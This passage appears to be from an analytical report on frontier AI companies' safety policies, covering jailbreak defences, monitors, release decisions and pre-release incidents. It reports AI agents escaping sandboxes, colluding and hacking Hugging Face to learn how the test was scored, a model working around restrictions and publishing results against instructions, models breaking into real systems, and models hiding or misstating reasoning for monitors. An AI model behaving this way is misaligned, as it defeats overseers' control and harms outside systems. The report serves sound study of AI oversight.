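The comparison flatters Astra somewhat, because OpenAI had chosen prompts that were meant to defeat earlier models. On the other hand, half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them. About one attack in 12 still worked at this stage, which is why OpenAI adds more layers:

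- A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's policy and can block it.
- For higher-risk uses, another classifier watches the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check runs.
- Accounts that behave suspiciously get a stricter version of the model's refusals, and OpenAI may suspend them.
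- A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can stop the task.

Four private companies tried to break the combined system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't. But OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI calls jailbreaks endemic and expects to keep finding more.

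The monitor for unauthorised actions has clearer gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can happen before it intervenes, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that models like Astra could, if instructed, evade monitors that read this reasoning. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better in most of OpenAI's sabotage tests, though they were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance.

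In the launch system card, OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and below High in AI self-improvement. Three weeks later, it released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated only High in cybersecurity and gave the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Customers therefore can't tell from the name "GPT-6" which rating or protections apply.

### Trusted access to Astra

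OpenAI gave access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then, in phases, to users of Daybreak Blue, its configuration for vetted defenders. Organisations can apply for access for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on extra account security, because anyone who took over a vetted account would have its permissions.

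When OpenAI asked Astra to prove that a flaw could be exploited, the default configuration completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue configuration completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, so vetting doesn't remove every limit.

OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the developer interface the task ends.

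### What the level describes

Astra's Critical rating reflects the weights at their most capable and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get from them. The default configuration and Daybreak Blue share the rating, even though one completes almost forty times as many of the exploit tasks as the other.

The risk from a product can also change while a rating based on the model's weights stays the same. Anthropic's August update let Fable 5 answer more biology questions without changing its weights. A mistake in that update could have immediately given the public access to a dangerous ability.

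paddo observed that Fable 5.1's published benchmark scores describe a combination of the model, its classifiers and the fallback model. Those scores are right for a customer deciding what to buy, but a government worried about theft of the model needs the Mythos score, because a thief would not be using the classifiers.

It would help if companies published one rating for the weights and, for each configuration, a measure of how much of the dangerous ability a user can reach. OpenAI's figures for Daybreak Blue are a good start, but they cover cooperative use. A full account would also have to estimate what a skilled attacker could get out of the default configuration.

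### Jailbreaks and the suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold it and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak.

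Anthropic's reply depended on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a particular kind of answer out of a model, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic doubts that any company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to keep narrow ones harmless and to make universal ones so hard to find that its monitoring can catch attackers before they succeed.

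Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. According to Anthropic, the method that worried the government was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

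Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government had not published its evidence. But if the company's description is accurate, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. Less than three months after the jailbreak had been a possible reason for a recall, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code and advertised this as a feature. The jailbreak had reportedly achieved close to the same thing.

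The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that access would return the next day. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Companies therefore can't assume that a government will accept the jailbreaks they consider tolerable.

### Stolen and downloadable weights

A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.2 would also have those of Mythos 5.2, without any of the filters or vetting. The copy would include the refusals Anthropic trained into the model, but a capable thief could remove them with further training. Only the underlying model's rating therefore matters if the weights are stolen.

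Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can't later hold back a configuration, withdraw a user's access or fix a filter, so before release they have to judge what someone could do with the model after removing all its safeguards.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. The researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and found that it still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, ruled out releasing a model that reached its high-risk threshold until the company had reduced the risk. For open-weight models, a threshold therefore works more like a ban on release than a list of required safeguards.

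These policies bind only the companies that wrote them, and another developer may later publish a model with similar abilities. Distillation could help such a developer catch up, which is one reason Anthropic tries to detect it.

Suppose a company restricts an ability in April and a downloadable model has the same ability by November. Defenders would have about half a year to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines.

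## Deciding whether to release, delay or hold back

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They normally tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission) only after deciding.

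### What the decision-makers must find

Amodei and the officer have to weigh risks against benefits. For each threat, the Risk Report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic then explains whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no maximum for this remaining risk, so Anthropic could release a model it found to pose a high risk, as long as it published its reasons.

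Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, less often than it releases new models. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI can release a model rated High only if the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As worded, this test is stricter than Anthropic's because a model's benefits can't make up for its dangers. But how strict it is in practice depends largely on how much risk the leadership accepts as sufficiently small.

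OpenAI set a stricter rule for Critical models, promising to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not yet specified any. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, having paused only some of its training, so the halt seems to have been narrower in practice than the wording suggests.

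Google's governance bodies must accept the remaining risk before a model is released externally. If the model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), they also need a safety case.

Anthropic's staff provide some check on its leaders. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can't veto a release, but any of them can object by anonymously reporting a suspected breach of the policy. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who receive it.

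### The promise Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy called this "a public commitment". Taken at face value, the promise applied whatever other companies did.

However, the promise always had exceptions. GovAI points out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version went further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. These exceptions were easy to miss,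 and GovAI thinks Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two are close for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its recommendation to the industry.

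The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to the industry is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Its much more demanding recommendation to the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they used the product or stole the weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for resisting attacks by states, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

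Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, companies protect against even malicious insiders, including their own chief executives. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, improve its testing, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

### The collective-action argument

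Anthropic's main reason for the change is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the combined risk falls only a little. The companies with the weakest protections then determine how fast development moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

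The argument depends on a pause having little influence on other companies, which is far from certain. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but still justifies a release would probably get a much weaker reaction.

Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence is also in tension with the argument. He thinks competitors copy responsible practices because job candidates and customers reward them, and that this effect is very strong. If he is right, some competitors might copy a pause too. He could correctly reply that a pause would be a far greater sacrifice than the practices they have copied so far, but that would mean the effect is weakest for the decisions that matter most.

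Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the security Anthropic had envisaged for later levels. RAND considers its highest standard, Security Level 5, "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

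Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. GovAI notes that the old rule also created a bad incentive, because a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. This is a serious problem when ratings depend as heavily on judgement as Anthropic's recent ones do.

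GovAI first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite but later took a more positive view. It saw three options for the company: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection. But it thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a set capability level.

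### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors are doing. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
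| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

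In the first case, a competitor can end the delay by catching up, even if Anthropic still can't show that its model is safe. In the second, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and one secretive company could prevent it from getting that evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a promise applies.

None of the three promises covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, in which several companies are close together and some have weak protections. In that situation, Anthropic may justify going ahead by citing its marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other companies' models already pose. In April 2026, it clarified that it may still choose to pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

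A company can reasonably consider marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other models already pose, but if every company reasons this way, the industry as a whole can take on too much risk. Suppose four companies each have a model that would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that its model adds only one point to the risk from the other three, yet together they add about four.

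Anthropic has put some limits on this kind of reasoning. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and it relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which Amodei and the officer don't have final approval under the policy. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major.

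The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

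OpenAI's condition is easier to meet if anyone can download the rival's model, because a second unprotected model may then add little danger. It is harder to meet if the rival can still cut off abusive users or withdraw its model, because attackers could then switch to OpenAI's equally unprotected product.

OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may relax them because of a competitor, much as Anthropic could under its old policy. Anthropic now starts with more modest commitments and promises to strengthen them if its competitors are careful or far behind. OpenAI therefore has to decide to weaken its protections, while Anthropic can stay at the lower level by doing nothing.

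### Rewriting the rules before a launch

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentary on the blog techtrenches.dev, criticizes Anthropic for replacing the one line that could have prevented a release with a line that documents it. The commentary accepts the reasoning of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that promising to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but objects that the most safety-focused company in the industry removed its founding promise without being forced to. Calling it "the one line" overstates the change, since the old promise had exceptions and the new policy still contains some promises to delay. But the criticism is fair for the situation that worried Anthropic most, because nothing in the policy now requires it to wait in that case.

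Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of what changed no later than the day it takes effect. This makes changes visible but does not guarantee outsiders time to object before a launch. At least three revisions have come shortly before a major launch.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

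Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The comparison with theft is plausible if the thief keeps the weights, but an insider who published them online would give a very large number of people an unguarded model. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard in time for the launch.

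Anthropic revised its test for automated AI research on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview. It described the revision as mostly clarification, but said this part included some substantive changes.

On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Fable 5 came out two weeks later, on 9 June, according to The Next Web's timeline. The change in wording could have mattered, because Anthropic was unsure whether the underlying model fell short of the threshold. But it probably made little difference to the release, since the broader biology and chemistry filters were in place anyway.

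The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove much. Anthropic published four revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, so some were likely to fall shortly before a launch by chance. A new model can also expose a badly worded threshold. The 29 April revision strengthened oversight by letting the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. GovAI considers it healthy for Anthropic to keep revising the policy as risks change.

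A promise that Anthropic can revise still has some force, because the company must publish and defend each change. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better classifiers. But the promise is weakest just before a launch, when the company has the most to lose from a delay. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion about such changes by rating each model under the version of the policy in force when testing began, or by rating it under both the old and new versions and publishing the results.

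### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for AI companies to slow down and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Some news reports treated separate delays as one. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a release delay, although Amodei's own words, which Johnson quotes at length, describe the release pause separately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly reported that the six-week delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

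| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers, with no date given | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Length not given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January | To secure the weights and improve the model's alignment |

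According to the essay, Anthropic had "recently" paused releases, so the pause began before the essay appeared. It applies to new models and doesn't withdraw those already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier. Because it covers only general release, Anthropic could seemingly still offer a new model to vetted users first, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Amodei said the training delay was a proactive step, not a response to a security incident. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were probably overblown, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

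Anthropic's policy probably did not require the release pause. In the essay announcing it, Amodei cited the quality of the classifiers and didn't mention a threshold. The promise to delay while in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but he wrote in the same essay that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The promise to match careful competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them can show their models are safe, which would be hard to reconcile with his call for laws to make them safer.

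Anthropic's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections is a possible exception. Under the plan, Anthropic must keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. If a new model's classifiers had fallen short, Anthropic would have had to fix them before release or depart from the plan. But Amodei described a standard that more capable models require, which suggests he was aiming above that minimum. The policy also has no cybersecurity threshold that could have applied if the concern was mainly hacking.

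The companies had already paused some work that summer. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

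These decisions weaken the claim that Anthropic would never hold back without a binding promise. They also make the company's behaviour hard to predict, because someone reading the policy in October could not have worked out that new releases would stop in November, or what would allow them to resume.

Amodei wants the law to fill some of the policy's gaps. He favours pausing training and deployment when a developer's safeguards haven't kept up, and suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when a pause is warranted. This partly answers GovAI's complaint that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. He still considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

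### Staff doubts and the charge of marketing

Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

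The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these doubts are in companies with thousands of employees. But people who work with unreleased models can see problems that the public can't, and Anthropic's later announcement that it had limited internal use of a model fits what the sources described.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic warned that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

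People often suspect that a company is advertising when it warns that its model is too dangerous to release, since the warning also implies that the model is extraordinarily powerful. 刘 (2026) reported in *模型太强而不敢发布* ("Models too powerful to release"), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, that some members of the public see these warnings as familiar boasting. 刘 suggested that more openness about how companies assess risk might do more to rebuild trust than repeated alarms.

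Anthropic's share price gives the sceptics some support. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, Nolan reported. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign that a very strong model was coming. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of investors' reasons for buying, and even weaker evidence of Amodei's reasons for the pause.

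Anthropic's actions are evidence against the view that its warning was advertising. It postponed launches that would have brought in revenue, and gave up at least six weeks of training in a close race. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The warning could also be true even if it was good publicity.

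Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less flattering, though he doesn't call the warnings marketing. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. He also argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while trying to set a good example, which encourages its competitors to do both, and that its example is still "woefully inadequate".

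Anthropic could make the release pause easier to judge by publishing how often attackers get past its classifiers and what rate it would accept. Otherwise, if it launches a new model soon after a competitor does, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the classifiers improved or the pressure to release became too strong.

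## Managing risks that arise before release

A company that holds back a model usually keeps training it, testing it and using it internally. Models learn partly by practising with software tools, so they can act on real computers before any customer uses them. A check on the day of public release is too late to prevent a model from breaking out of a test or damaging the company's own systems before then.

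AI companies recognized in principle that risks can arise before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features that company policies share. But the strongest protections mostly took effect at release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the full safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI gave no model that rating until Astra in September 2026, so the requirement applied to no models for more than a year.

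### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

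A rating designed around outside users would have missed this, because no criminal had asked for help and filters on users' requests had nothing to block. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development"), an article from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. A release check therefore wouldn't have caught it either.

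OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, as testers often do. A model may therefore be most dangerous during such tests.

OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. At the time, OpenAI was concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. To decide how closely to monitor the test, it therefore needed a good estimate of the model's ability, which the test was supposed to provide.

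### Failures that appeared only in internal use

Another OpenAI model caused problems after it had gone through the company's usual tests. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and gave some staff limited, monitored access. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

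OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then withdrew the model from staff and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look harmless can form a harmful sequence. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

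Replaying known failures is a good way to check a repair, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure. Mowshowitz is harsher in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, on the blog thezvi, where he says he thinks a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and concludes that a company should start with a small, closely watched group of users. That is sensible if the first failures are small enough to survive, but that becomes harder to count on as models improve.

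### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned even though the setup was faulty, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

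A misuse rating measures how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm, but the people giving instructions in these tests were authorised and meant no harm. The outcome depended on whether the model detected that its target was real and stopped. Vetting users would not have helped, because they were running the company's own tests. All four break-ins could also happen without crossing a threshold in Anthropic's main policy. That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its threshold for misaligned models covers only sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe.

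### OpenAI's pauses and its new monitoring

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for succeeding. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of how the models behaved.

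OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar rule would probably have covered the model that escaped in July. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also monitored every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and refer suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. If these reviewers find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure calls for caution when the evidence is uncertain, as does Anthropic's 2025 rule on unclear test results.

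The system was soon tested when, on 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If OpenAI classed this as a breach of a critical boundary, as it surely should have, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers.

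OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That would have saved little time in September, when the delay was in deciding to stop. More usefully, the system now stops work automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

### From safety arguments to stage-by-stage rules

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting.

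A safety case is harder to make for training, because the model changes during the run. A model that behaved well last week may not behave well next week, so the argument has to rest more on the barriers around the model than on its good behaviour. OpenAI called safety cases a goal, but doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out requirements for three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

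- **Research:** OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.
- **Internal deployment:** Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. It has the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as a public model.
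- **External deployment:** OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. For its most capable models, outsiders test the safeguards too.

OpenAI had already introduced a version of the second check for Astra. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described a mandatory alignment test that the model had to pass before wider internal use. The November rules extend this requirement to other frontier models, so even a model that OpenAI never plans to sell must pass a review before staff can use it freely.

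The review is still largely internal. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. But the word "may" means that some decisions could go ahead without the group. The pressure to approve also differs from the pressure before a launch, because the people waiting for the model are colleagues who want to use it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and 14-day wait

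Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models. If a model's risks clearly exceed those the company has already analysed, Anthropic must produce a new analysis within 30 days. This prevents it from using a much more dangerous model for long without examining the risks in writing. But the rule lets Anthropic use the model in the meantime, and an incident involving an agent with access to a company's systems can unfold much faster than that. OpenAI's September incident, for example, lasted about three hours.

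A separate rule covers models that help build their successors. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement the same month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Filters on a public product do little to reduce this risk, because the people most likely to use a model to speed up AI research are the researchers who made it.

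When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research on its successors (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He recommends 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026).

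Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each model out of most or all of the work on its immediate successor. The current 14-day wait keeps it out for about a fifth of that period, and older models can continue the work in the meantime, so the rule probably slows research only slightly. Its main use may be to give testers two weeks to find a badly misaligned model before it can influence the training of the next one.

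The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, whether or not the model has passed a test. It also wouldn't have prevented any of the break-ins, because they happened during tests, which can continue throughout the wait.

### Google's rules for internal use

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Staff must argue that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level even if nobody outside Google will use the model. The periodic reviews for its lower Stealth and Situational Awareness threshold also cover internal use.

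On paper, Google's safety-case rule is stronger than Anthropic's 30-day rule, which allows the analysis to be done after the model is already in use. But Google's rule applies only once a model reaches one of the research thresholds, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must show or do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
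| OpenAI: monitoring | Training or testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, or stop | Safety, security and research staff |
| OpenAI: internal deployment | A plan to let staff use a model outside the research environment | Test results on the model's behaviour and how well monitors can follow it | Internal safety review, with board oversight |
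| OpenAI: external deployment | A planned release | Further safety tests and a review of internal alerts | Internal safety review, with outside testers for the most capable models |
| Anthropic: 30-day rule | An internal model whose risks clearly exceed those already analysed | A new analysis within 30 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Keep the model out of research on later models | Anthropic |
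| Google DeepMind: AI research | Large-scale internal use of a model at a research threshold | A safety case | Google's governance bodies |

### Delay and computing costs against the benefit

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors, or about a sixth of the combined total. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the estimate covers only the work that OpenAI monitors. Monitoring is still a large recurring expense, and OpenAI could use the same chips to train models or serve customers.

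The pauses also slowed development. OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models and later 11 days of work on its most capable ones, and some projects waited longer. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra within a month of first suspecting that the model was Critical. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a bigger sacrifice, equal to about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its rivals.

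Anthropic used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. However, a capable agent needs only one exploitable weakness to compromise a system, and fixing these issues also protects the model weights from theft.

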